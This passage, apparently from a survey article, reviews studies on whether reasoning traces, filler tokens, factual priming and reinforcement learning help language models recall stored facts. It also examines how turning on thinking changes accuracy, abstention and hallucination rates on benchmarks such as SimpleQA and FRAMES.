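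In most of the models trained to think, thinking increased the share of questions answered correctly at least once, the share answered correctly nearly every time, and the shares at levels in between. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the three larger Gemma models answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer reliably. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. Training models to think may therefore matter, although these models also differ in other ways.

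This is evidence that variety between answers isn't the main explanation for models trained to think. It doesn't rule out variety within a trace, where a model might consider several candidates and choose the best.

Separating inference from recall is harder. If a model hasn't stored an obscure fact, it may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The strongest models also provide few cases for comparison. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 of the facts, and thinking recovered about six of those. Calderon and colleagues favor recall because the questions are single-hop and need no complex deduction. That is reasonable, but a model can still narrow down a single-hop answer from clues. (Experiments that alter the trace itself test the possible mechanisms more directly.)

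### Better recall without a reasoning trace

If a model has stored facts that it struggles to recall, training might help it recall them without reasoning. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning in *Beyond Reasoning*. For each training question, the model produced five short answers without reasoning. A grader scored each answer 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, and training made the answers that scored 1 more likely.

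Practice on the test facts would have spoiled the experiment. The researchers therefore searched for similar training and test questions, had a language model judge whether they concerned the same fact, and removed the matching test questions. Accuracy changed as follows, in per cent, before → after training:

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
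| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain across all 12 combinations was about 27%. Training on one benchmark also improved results on others, apart from SimpleQA, which was so hard that the models rarely produced a correct answer for training to reward.

Other methods helped less than reinforcement learning. A chain-of-thought prompt gave smaller and less consistent gains, and taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model made little difference. Supervised training on the correct answers did little on Natural Questions, but on PopQA it brought Qwen to 22.1%, close to the 22.3% from reinforcement learning.

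Yang and colleagues argue that training helped the models recall knowledge they already had. They sampled 128 answers to each question from the untrained model and looked at the Natural Questions items where its most likely answer was wrong. Training fixed about 52% of these errors when the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the 128 samples, but only 6% to 13% when it had never appeared. With one or two attempts, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. When both had 256 attempts, they did almost equally well.

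Some of the gain may come from clearer answers. The researchers compared the grader with humans on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grader never accepted an answer that the humans rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 correct answers from before training and only 5 from after. Correct answers rose from 56 to 64 by the humans' count and from 45 to 59 by the grader's. The samples are small, but they suggest the grader may overstate the improvement in recall.

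In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) also found that training on some facts can improve access to others. They trained Qwen3-8B on rare facts that it couldn't recall, then tested it on common facts about different relations that it had also failed to recall. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised training on the same data reached only 1%. Repeatedly training the model on its own correct answers worked almost as well as reinforcement learning, at 9.6%. A similar method was clearly weaker in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so it is unclear how much the model needs to learn from its wrong answers.

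Training can also make recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The model could apparently still recognise many answers it no longer produced. Exact match also penalises changes in wording, which may explain some of the fall.

### Could the model be guessing?

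WikiProfile's encoding tasks supply about 100 words of context, which may remind a model of a stored fact but may also contain clues that make the answer easier to guess. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the context didn't give most answers away. But a larger model could make better use of the same clues. Testing models on Wikipedia pages about events after their training ended would help check this, because any success would have to come from inference or guessing.

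A much smaller hint raises the same problem. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started a model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. Across 16 open models, this fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Random first tokens lowered accuracy, so starting the reply for the model doesn't by itself explain the gain.

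Even one token can rule out many wrong answers, so Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with incorrect ones that fit the same type of answer and were about as probable beforehand. The models continued the correct openings with more confidence, which suggests that they contained some information about the answer. When they reasoned without the hint, they also solved, in at least some attempts, most of the questions that the hint had corrected. But the researchers could rarely find the right opening without using the correct answer.

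Repeated attempts have a similar weakness as evidence of stored knowledge. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), Llama3-8B's top choice was correct for 17.2% of questions from the DBpedia database, but the correct answer was among its top five for 57.9%. A model asked for Washington's state capital might rank Olympia just below Seattle because it has stored the fact, or because Olympia is one of a few cities it associates with the state.

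Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored knowledge in a model's hidden states. They collected about 1,000 answers to each of some 1,700 questions and measured how well different methods ranked the correct ones:

knowledge score = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Two candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, making eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of these pairs. A simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states, and trained on other questions, did so in all eight.

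Across three models, the classifier's knowledge score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best method based on output probabilities (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though it hadn't appeared in any of the 1,000 samples and the researchers had to add it. This is evidence that hidden states contain information that rarely reaches the output. But the classifier was choosing from a list, and it could have used general signs of plausibility as well as the specific fact.

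The share of facts that a model appears to have stored also depends on which facts researchers test. Wikipedia is probably prominent in the training data, and WikiProfile includes only facts with a single, stable answer that a search could confirm. A model that encodes 98% of these may have stored a far smaller share of facts about local events, specialist work or other subjects with little written about them, so missing knowledge could cause more of its errors on those subjects.

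## How can reasoning help a model recall a single fact?

Reasoning helps models answer questions about a single stored fact, even though such questions have no steps to work through. Experiments point to two causes. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and the facts it writes down can act as cues for the one it needs. The most direct evidence for both causes comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

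### Reciting before answering

Having models recall related material before answering is older than reasoning models. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had models write a passage from memory and then use it to answer. They argued that models learn facts from running text, which rarely has the form of a question. A textbook may print "3.14159 26535" but is unlikely to state that the tenth decimal of π is 5. A model that writes out the digits first can find the answer in them.

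The method has two steps. The model sees a few questions paired with passages and writes a passage for the new question. That passage then goes into a second prompt, and the model answers. Sun and colleagues repeated this 20 times per question and took the most common answer. These are the percentages of exact matches, with five examples in the prompt:

| Dataset | Model | Direct answer | 20 recitations and a vote |
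|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PaLM-62B | 25.8 | 28.7 |
| Natural Questions | Codex | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| Natural Questions | UL2-20B | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| Natural Questions | OPT-30B | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| TriviaQA | UL2-20B | 48.7 | 53.4 |
| TriviaQA | OPT-30B | 45.9 | 49.0 |

The comparison favours recitation, because the direct method had one attempt and no vote. A vote over 20 direct answers would have been a fairer baseline. In the paper's breakdown of the TriviaQA results, a single recitation led to a correct answer 45.7% of the time for UL2 and 42.6% for OPT, about 3 points worse than answering directly. Reciting therefore helped on this dataset only when combined with voting.

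Sun and colleagues compared recitation with chain-of-thought prompting on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, and gave both methods 20 attempts. Recitation scored 0.9 to 2.7 points higher with PaLM, UL2 and OPT.

The content of the passage also seemed to matter. On TriviaQA, UL2 answered correctly 81% of the time when its passage contained the answer and 21% of the time when it did not, though easy questions would produce some of this gap anyway. Generated-knowledge prompting, a related method from the same year, has a model write relevant statements before it answers commonsense questions. Both methods prescribe what the model should write, whereas a reasoning model's trace has no prescribed form, so it is less obvious which part of it helps.

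### What 100 attempts can show

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, using 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book datasets. SimpleQA-Verified has varied, difficult questions. EntityQuestions uses fixed templates, and the researchers chose four: which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book, and whom a person married. Questions of these four types have many possible answers, so lucky guesses are rare.

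Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model gives *c* correct answers in *n* attempts, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 5 of 100 attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, its pass@10 is 42%, its pass@50 is 97% and its pass@100 is 100%.

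Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets. The gain was often larger at high *k*, and Qwen's pass@k on SimpleQA-Verified nearly doubled at some values of *k*.

A high pass@k shows that a model can produce a correct answer, but not how likely any single answer is to be correct. In the example, a user who asks once will get a wrong answer 95% of the time, and a user who asks 100 times can't tell which five answers are right. A high pass@k still matters to developers, because training can make a rare correct answer more common.

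In a later summary of the study, Gekhman and colleagues describe the answers that thinking adds as "virtually unrecoverable" without it. Whether an answer seems unrecoverable depends on the number of attempts. An answer with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, while one with a 0.1% chance per attempt has a 10% chance. Some of the answers they describe as unrecoverable may therefore have been rare.

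Varied guessing can also raise pass@k. If a model knew only that the answer was one of 50 equally likely years, 100 random guesses would include the right year 87% of the time. This is a greater risk on SimpleQA-Verified, which includes questions about dates, than on EntityQuestions, where thinking also helped. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking also makes more answers reliably correct, which is further evidence against guessing as the main explanation.

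Qwen's sampling settings also complicate the comparison. The software sampled only from the most probable tokens that together held 80% of the probability with thinking off, and 95% with thinking on. A tighter limit removes unlikely answers, which lowers pass@k most at high values of *k*. The temperature was slightly higher with thinking off, which would have offset some of the difference by making sampling more random. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes, so its results are easier to interpret.

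To summarise each curve in one number, Gekhman and colleagues calculate the relative gain at every *k* from 1 to 100 and take a weighted average, with *k* as the weight:

Ω = Σ k × (pass@k with thinking − pass@k without) / (pass@k without) ÷ Σ k

Suppose Ω is computed from only two values of *k*, and thinking raises pass@1 from 20% to 26%, a relative gain of 30%, and pass@2 from 30% to 45%, a relative gain of 50%. Then Ω is (1 × 30 + 2 × 50) / 3, or 43%. Over the full range, values of *k* above 70 carry just over half the weight and pass@1 carries only 0.02%, so Ω almost entirely measures reachability.

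Ω was highest for Qwen, the weakest of the three models, and higher on SimpleQA-Verified than on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking compensates for poor recall. That may be right, but Ω is a relative measure, so the same gain in points raises it more when a model starts lower. A gain of 10 percentage points is a 50% improvement for a model that starts at 20% and a 20% improvement for one that starts at 50%.

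Thinking helped with simple questions too, so its benefit can be explained without assuming that it breaks questions into parts. If that were the main way it helped, it should help most with complex questions. About 90% of SimpleQA-Verified is single-hop, and the dataset labels questions that need several steps or some reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign of a larger Ω on these complex questions, but there were too few of them to rule out a difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the uncertainty was so large that thinking might not have helped with them at all.

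### Extra computation without content

One explanation is that the trace acts as a computational buffer, because each additional token, whatever its content, gives the model another pass through its layers before it answers.

To test this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model write a new answer. Accuracy on a single answer was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 20.6% with thinking off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%.

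Some of that gain might come from the mode itself, if training included more examples with thinking on. To control for this, the researchers also tested a trace with the phrase only once. Repeating the phrase gave consistently better results across the pass@k curves, so length helped beyond the effect of the mode. The single-answer gains of 5.6 and 9.7 points include the effects of both mode and length.

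For example, when asked what year the chemist and inventor Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with thinking off and 2018, the correct year, with thinking on. In its trace, the model had only restated the question and planned a search it could not carry out. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but answered incorrectly with the single phrase.

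On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler raised Ω until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, but Ω then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. A trace of one short phrase and a trace of 16,000 tokens may both be unlike those in the model's training, so an ordinary length could help because it is familiar as well as because it allows more computation.

How close does filler come to real reasoning? The paper gives single-answer accuracy for both, but not on the same questions:

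| Dataset | Thinking off, 1,000 questions | Repeated filler, 1,000 questions | Full reasoning, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% (975 questions) |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% (961 questions) |

The full-reasoning figures come from a separate analysis, which left out questions for which none of the 100 traces stated only correct facts. With the 25 missing SimpleQA-Verified questions included, the model's accuracy would be between 27.2%, if it got them all wrong, and 29.7%, if it got them all right. For EntityQuestions, the same range is 54.7% to 58.6%. The missing questions were probably hard, so the true figures would be near the lower ends of these ranges.

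Within these limits, filler produced 62% to 85% of the single-answer gain on SimpleQA-Verified. On EntityQuestions it produced at least 75%, and may have matched full reasoning. But Gekhman and colleagues found that no length of filler matched full reasoning over the whole range of *k*. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter less for a typical single answer than for reaching answers the model rarely gives.

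### Why earlier filler experiments found little

The 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting had tested the same idea without success. Models wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. On maths word problems, they did about as well as with no reasoning at all. In another test, the models gave the answer before the reasoning. That didn't help either, so examples that contain reasoning don't seem to work just by activating relevant knowledge. But this test reveals little about whether cues in a model's own reasoning help, because the model had already answered before it wrote any.

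In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced reasoning with dots on eight multiple-choice tasks and found no gain in accuracy. Real reasoning raised accuracy from 59% to 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and from 82% to 84% on OpenBookQA. Accuracy on both fell slightly when the string of dots was long.

Models could learn to use filler, however. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added a special pause token to the training text of models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model improved on eight of nine tasks, including two tests of fact recall, when both its initial training and its later training on each task included pauses. Adding pauses only in the later stage gave smaller and less consistent gains, and ordinary dots did not help a model without this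 training.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a 34-million-parameter model to decide whether any three items in a list of number sequences add up to zero, ignoring carries. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer but failed without them. It learned to use the dots only after seeing worked solutions whose steps could all run at the same time, and not from solutions in which each step depended on the last.

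Goyal and colleagues distinguish the width of a computation from its depth. Filler tokens add width. With 20 input tokens and 10 pauses, each layer does 30 operations in parallel instead of 20. But the filler text is fixed, so nothing the model computes in its last layer can return to the first. When a model chooses its own tokens, each choice does feed back into the first layer. With 50 layers and 10 reasoning tokens, up to about 500 layers of computation can then run in sequence. Gekhman and colleagues describe the buffer as a way past the depth limit of a single pass, but the repeated phrase in their test adds only width, so the test doesn't capture any benefit from greater depth.

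Newer and larger models can use filler without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used chains of facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without any written reasoning:

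| Question | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Chain of two facts | Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% |
| Chain of two facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% |
| Chain of three facts | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 34% |

(Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and notes a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.)

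Brauer and colleagues also found that in DeepSeek V3, the answer drew less directly on the question and more on the filler tokens, which in turn drew on the question. When they translated the hidden states at each filler token into words and numbers, they could often read the facts the model needed. They then took pairs of questions with different facts but the same added number, and copied the model's stored activity at the filler tokens from one question to the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the source question rose from about 96th to 11th among the candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer outright 13% of the time. So the filler positions contained information about a particular fact, and the model used it.

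These results don't show that filler helps a model recall a single fact, because every question also required addition or a second step. In DeepSeek's wrong answers to the two-fact sums, both facts were usually readable at the filler tokens, but their sum was missing. The extra computation may have helped more with combining facts than with finding them. Filler did not help Qwen 3 480B with addition, so large models don't necessarily benefit from it. The main evidence for single facts in a model trained to reason is still the "Let me think." experiment.

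### Do related facts prime the answer?

On simple questions, the reasoning traces in Gekhman and colleagues' study contained candidate answers, search plans and related facts, but rarely logical arguments. The researchers suggest that stating related facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. The name comes from priming in psychology, in which thinking about one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

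To separate the facts from the rest of the trace, they used Gemini models to process each one:

1. Extract every statement that is a complete, self-contained fact.
2. Remove facts that only repeat the question.
3. Remove facts that link the correct answer to the question, then do the same for the answer the model actually gave.

They gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash either as extra context in the prompt, with thinking off, or in place of the reasoning trace, with thinking on. Each version had a control of similar length that contained no facts. The control was a repeated statement that the context contained no factual information when thinking was off, and a repeated "Let me think." when it was on.

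Both fact lists raised pass@k well above their controls, and Gekhman and colleagues report that a short list recovered most of the gain from reasoning. The list worked better with thinking on, and in that setting it matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions with far less text.

The researchers' main example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off. It again answered Birendra. When given the control text, it answered Prithvi, the seventh king.

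This example may involve more than priming. Listing the first nine kings rules out nine wrong answers and identifies the tenth king's predecessor, so the model only has to name the next in line, which is easier than finding a king by number. The list therefore serves partly as step-by-step reasoning, even though the question asks for a single fact.

### Could leftover hints explain the gain?

The filter removed statements that revealed the answer, but not every mention of it. For a question about who wrote a certain novel, it would remove "Jane Smith wrote this novel" but could keep "Jane Smith also wrote a collection of essays". The second sentence still shows the model the right name, whereas the control text contains no names.

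Gekhman and colleagues checked this with a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer or a more specific or more general version of it. With thinking off, performance was worse with this list than with the original, but still considerably better than with the control. Mentions of the answer therefore explain only part of the gain. The stricter filter also removed facts that might have been useful cues for other reasons, so the drop may overstate how much the mentions alone contributed.

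Clues that don't name the answer are harder to exclude. If the list said that the author was born in Dublin in 1854 and died in Paris in 1900, it would point to Oscar Wilde without naming him. Priming may well work through such clues, but it matters whether they appear in the trace before or after the answer. A model that recalls Wilde first and then adds details about his life did not use those details to recall him. If the experiment later supplied the same details, they would help the model recall him again, and this would mistakenly be counted as priming.

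The researchers filtered facts by their content, not their position. A stricter test would keep only facts that the model wrote before it first mentioned the answer. If these worked nearly as well as the full list, that would be much stronger evidence that the facts had led to the answer.

The control text could also be closer to the real lists. A repeated sentence matches their length but is monotonous and contains no information about any subject. Using true facts about an unrelated subject would show whether the model needs related facts or just does better with normal text. Using facts about other people or products of the same kind would show how closely related the facts need to be.

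The experiments are still good evidence that content matters, because the fact lists beat filler of similar length in both modes. But they don't show exactly how much of the gain comes from content and how much from computation. A list of facts also adds tokens, and the two effects may overlap, so the shares that filler and facts recover need not add up to 100%. Priming also depends on the model recalling its cues correctly, and traces that contain false facts more often end in wrong answers.

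### Prompting and training models to reason for recall

If a trace can improve recall, models may not be writing the most useful traces by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models. For three of them, they also forced an empty trace. A separate model picked out the answer that each response stated most confidently, and the answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. The results, in per cent, were:

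| Model | Dataset | Empty trace | Default reasoning | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Natural Questions | 24.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Natural Questions | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
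| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA | not tested | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Natural Questions | not tested | 57.0 | 58.1 |

Reasoning raised the score by an average of 6.9 points, while the cue added only 0.8. The cue helped in all eight comparisons, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt contrast this with maths, where the cue slightly lowered the scores of three models. They suggest that models have learned to reason well about maths but not about their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 is an exception, because the cue raised its maths score by 1.2 points, about as much as it raised its Natural Questions score.

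The cue didn't have to produce long chains of facts. GPT-OSS-20B's default traces on TriviaQA averaged only 94 tokens, with 41 for correct answers and 174 for wrong ones. A model is likely to write more when it can't find the answer, so this difference doesn't show that short traces are better.

Training had a larger effect. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. The model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer, and was rewarded for the answer and its format, not the content of the trace. An exact match earned 1 point, a longer response that contained the answer earned 0.5, and a badly formatted response lost 0.1.

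Exact matches on TriviaQA rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain came from better formatting, which the reward encouraged. A more lenient score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The lenient score also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, although the model had not trained on either. On SimpleQA, the rise from 3.5% to 4.1% was not statistically significant. Supervised training on the model's own correct traces helped less, raising the lenient score on TriviaQA to 63.8%.

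It isn't clear that the model learned to reason better. Its average trace on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt could not identify a consistent improvement in what it wrote. Often it just reached the right answer sooner. For example, when asked who wrote the stories in *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model suggested Rabindranath Tagore before answering "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

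That trace contains no related facts that could have primed the answer, and it leaves very little room for extra computation. The training may instead have made Kipling easier to recall directly, just as Yang and colleagues improved direct recall with reinforcement learning on short answers without reasoning. Running the trained model with an empty trace would help settle this. If the model kept most of its improvement, the training would have strengthened direct recall. If most of the improvement disappeared, the model would still depend on the trace.

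## Does reasoning reduce hallucination when a model answers from memory?

Turning thinking on usually makes a model's answers from memory more reliable. It doesn't always reduce the number of false answers, because the model may also attempt more questions. Longer thinking rarely improves accuracy much, and in several models it increases the number of false answers. Comparisons between reasoning models and other models have mixed results, partly because the models also differ in many other ways.

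### Answering more and answering better

A model can give a false answer only to a question that it answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore a product:

hallucination rate = share of questions answered × error rate among those answered

Suppose a model gets the same 100 questions with thinking off and on:

| Mode | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
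| Thinking off | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Thinking on | 80 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 37.5% |

The hallucination rate rises from 20% (0.50 × 0.40) to 30% (0.80 × 0.375). Accuracy also rises, from 30% to 50%, and each answer given is slightly more likely to be true (62.5%, up from 60%). Reporting only one of these figures is misleading.

Thinking adds 20 correct answers and 10 false ones, so it is worthwhile unless a false answer does more than twice as much harm as a correct answer does good.

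The error rate among answered questions can also fall without any improvement in recall, if the model declines the questions it is least certain about. Accuracy across all questions helps distinguish better recall from extra caution, because only the former raises it.

### Thinking on and off in the same model

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested six models in both modes without search tools. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions often need several facts. One asks which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died. They instructed most models to answer only when sure and otherwise say "I don't know", but omitted this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them decline over 80% of questions.

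The table gives their results in per cent, with thinking off → on. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Questions answered | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 44.6 → 56.3 | 54.9 → 26.5 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 97.4 → 62.7 | 84.6 → 64.8 |
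| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 41.7 → 70.5 | 69.8 → 68.2 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 60.5 → 72.2 | 62.0 → 64.1 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 80.9 → 33.3 | 95.3 → 90.1 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 52.6 → 36.5 | 92.4 → 90.7 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 14.6 → 64.9 | 10.4 → 15.4 | 25.0 → 80.3 | 41.6 → 19.2 |
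| FRAMES | GPT-5 mini | 22.0 → 47.1 | 61.9 → 30.8 | 83.9 → 77.9 | 73.8 → 39.5 |
| FRAMES | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 → 32.8 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 42.0 → 58.7 | 59.8 → 44.1 |
| FRAMES | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.4 → 52.8 | 42.0 → 37.1 | 92.4 → 89.9 | 45.5 → 41.3 |
| FRAMES | Qwen3-8B | 8.3 → 17.0 | 64.3 → 37.4 | 72.6 → 54.4 | 88.6 → 68.8 |
| FRAMES | Qwen3-14B | 8.6 → 18.3 | 37.0 → 34.1 | 45.6 → 52.4 | 81.1 → 65.1 |

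Thinking raised accuracy in 10 of the 12 comparisons and lowered the hallucination rate in 8. In the four where the hallucination rate rose, the model also answered more questions, and in three of those its answers were more reliable than without thinking. The exception was Claude on SimpleQA, where only the thinking-mode prompt included an instruction to use the whole thinking budget.

Hallucination falls for different reasons in different models. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 answered more questions with thinking on and still gave fewer false answers, because it got twice as many right. This fits the evidence that thinking helps models recall facts they have stored. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell much further, from 77.1% to 30.0%, almost entirely because it declined to answer more often. Declining at random would have cut its accuracy from 3.8% to about 1.6%, but accuracy only fell to 3.3%. The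 model must have either declined less often on questions it could already answer correctly or recalled a few new answers.

The gains on FRAMES are harder to attribute to recall alone, since thinking could also have helped the models combine facts. In the table, "on" means the lowest thinking setting that Zhao and colleagues tested, so these results don't show the effect of long reasoning.

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) looked at longer answers. They held three-turn conversations with models about law, research, medicine and programming, and told the models to cite sources. They sampled claims from the answers and counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it, except in programming, where they judged whole responses. Without web search, thinking lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to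 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate hardly changed, at 75.8% without thinking and 76.8% with it.

These rates are not comparable with those on SimpleQA because they are mostly shares of claims rather than questions, and a true claim with the wrong citation counts against the model. They do suggest that the benefit of thinking does not come only from abstention, which was much less common in these long answers than in short ones.

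Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions, many of them about obscure or invented artworks and research papers. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 declined significantly more of these, while DeepSeek declined fewer. So the effect of thinking on how often a model declines to answer varies between models.

In all such comparisons, a model may reason in its visible answer even with thinking mode off, a problem that *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines. If some of the "off" answers contained reasoning, the measured difference between the modes would understate the effect of reasoning.

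### Answers that thinking corrects or spoils

An overall gain can hide individual losses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared each Qwen3 model's answers to the same TriviaQA questions in both modes. The table gives the share of all questions in per cent:

| Model size | Wrong, then corrected by thinking | Right, then spoiled by thinking | Right in both modes | Wrong in both modes |
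|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.3 | 5.4 | 19.3 | 63.0 |
| 4B | 12.2 | 5.8 | 34.0 | 48.1 |
| 8B | 11.7 | 7.5 | 44.7 | 36.1 |
| 14B | 10.5 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 30.4 |
| 32B | 10.2 | 6.3 | 54.9 | 28.6 |

Thinking corrected more answers than it spoiled at every model size, but the net gain shrank from 6.9 points for the smallest model (1.7B) to 4.0 for the largest (32B) because the larger models had fewer wrong answers to correct. The larger models still used thinking better. It corrected 26% of wrong answers in the 32B model, compared with 16% in the 1.7B model, and spoiled 10% of right answers, compared with 22%.

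Wang and colleagues use the name "thinking-induced hallucination" for answers that were right without thinking but wrong with it. Their counts don't fully support the name. They scored answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" after thinking would count as a hallucination if the model had answered correctly without thinking. Sampling can also change some answers between two runs in the same mode. To know how many of the errors were due to thinking, we would need to count how often right answers also became wrong in a second run without thinking.

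The reasoning traces for the spoiled answers often contained phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" and "But wait". The model was apparently uncertain about these facts, which makes it more likely to change its answer for either reason.

### Facts too new for the model to know

If a model has never met a fact, better recall can't help, and it should admit that it doesn't know. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested this with additions to the video game Minecraft. They wrote 300 questions about items and features that entered the game's wiki after March 2025. One of them asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. (The answer is 4.)

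One study tested 13 models with thinking on and off, without giving them any documents. Thinking made 8 of the models significantly less likely to admit that they didn't know, by 14 percentage points on average, and made none significantly more likely. Across all 27 models in the study, counting each mode separately, the models admitted ignorance on only 17.1% of these questions on average.

Most of the lost admissions became denials that the item existed. In a version of the test that supplied older wiki pages, Qwen3-32B with thinking on replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and so would give 0 armor points. This is a factual hallucination, but Llama 3.3 70B made a different mistake. It treated the item as real and invented a figure of 8.

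Thakur and colleagues reached a different finding about how harmful thinking was here when they counted denials as abstentions. Their prompt didn't mention that the game might contain newer items than the model knew about, and they haven't tested whether such a warning would reduce the denials. When the prompt included wiki pages, the effect of thinking varied by model.

### Does thinking for longer help?

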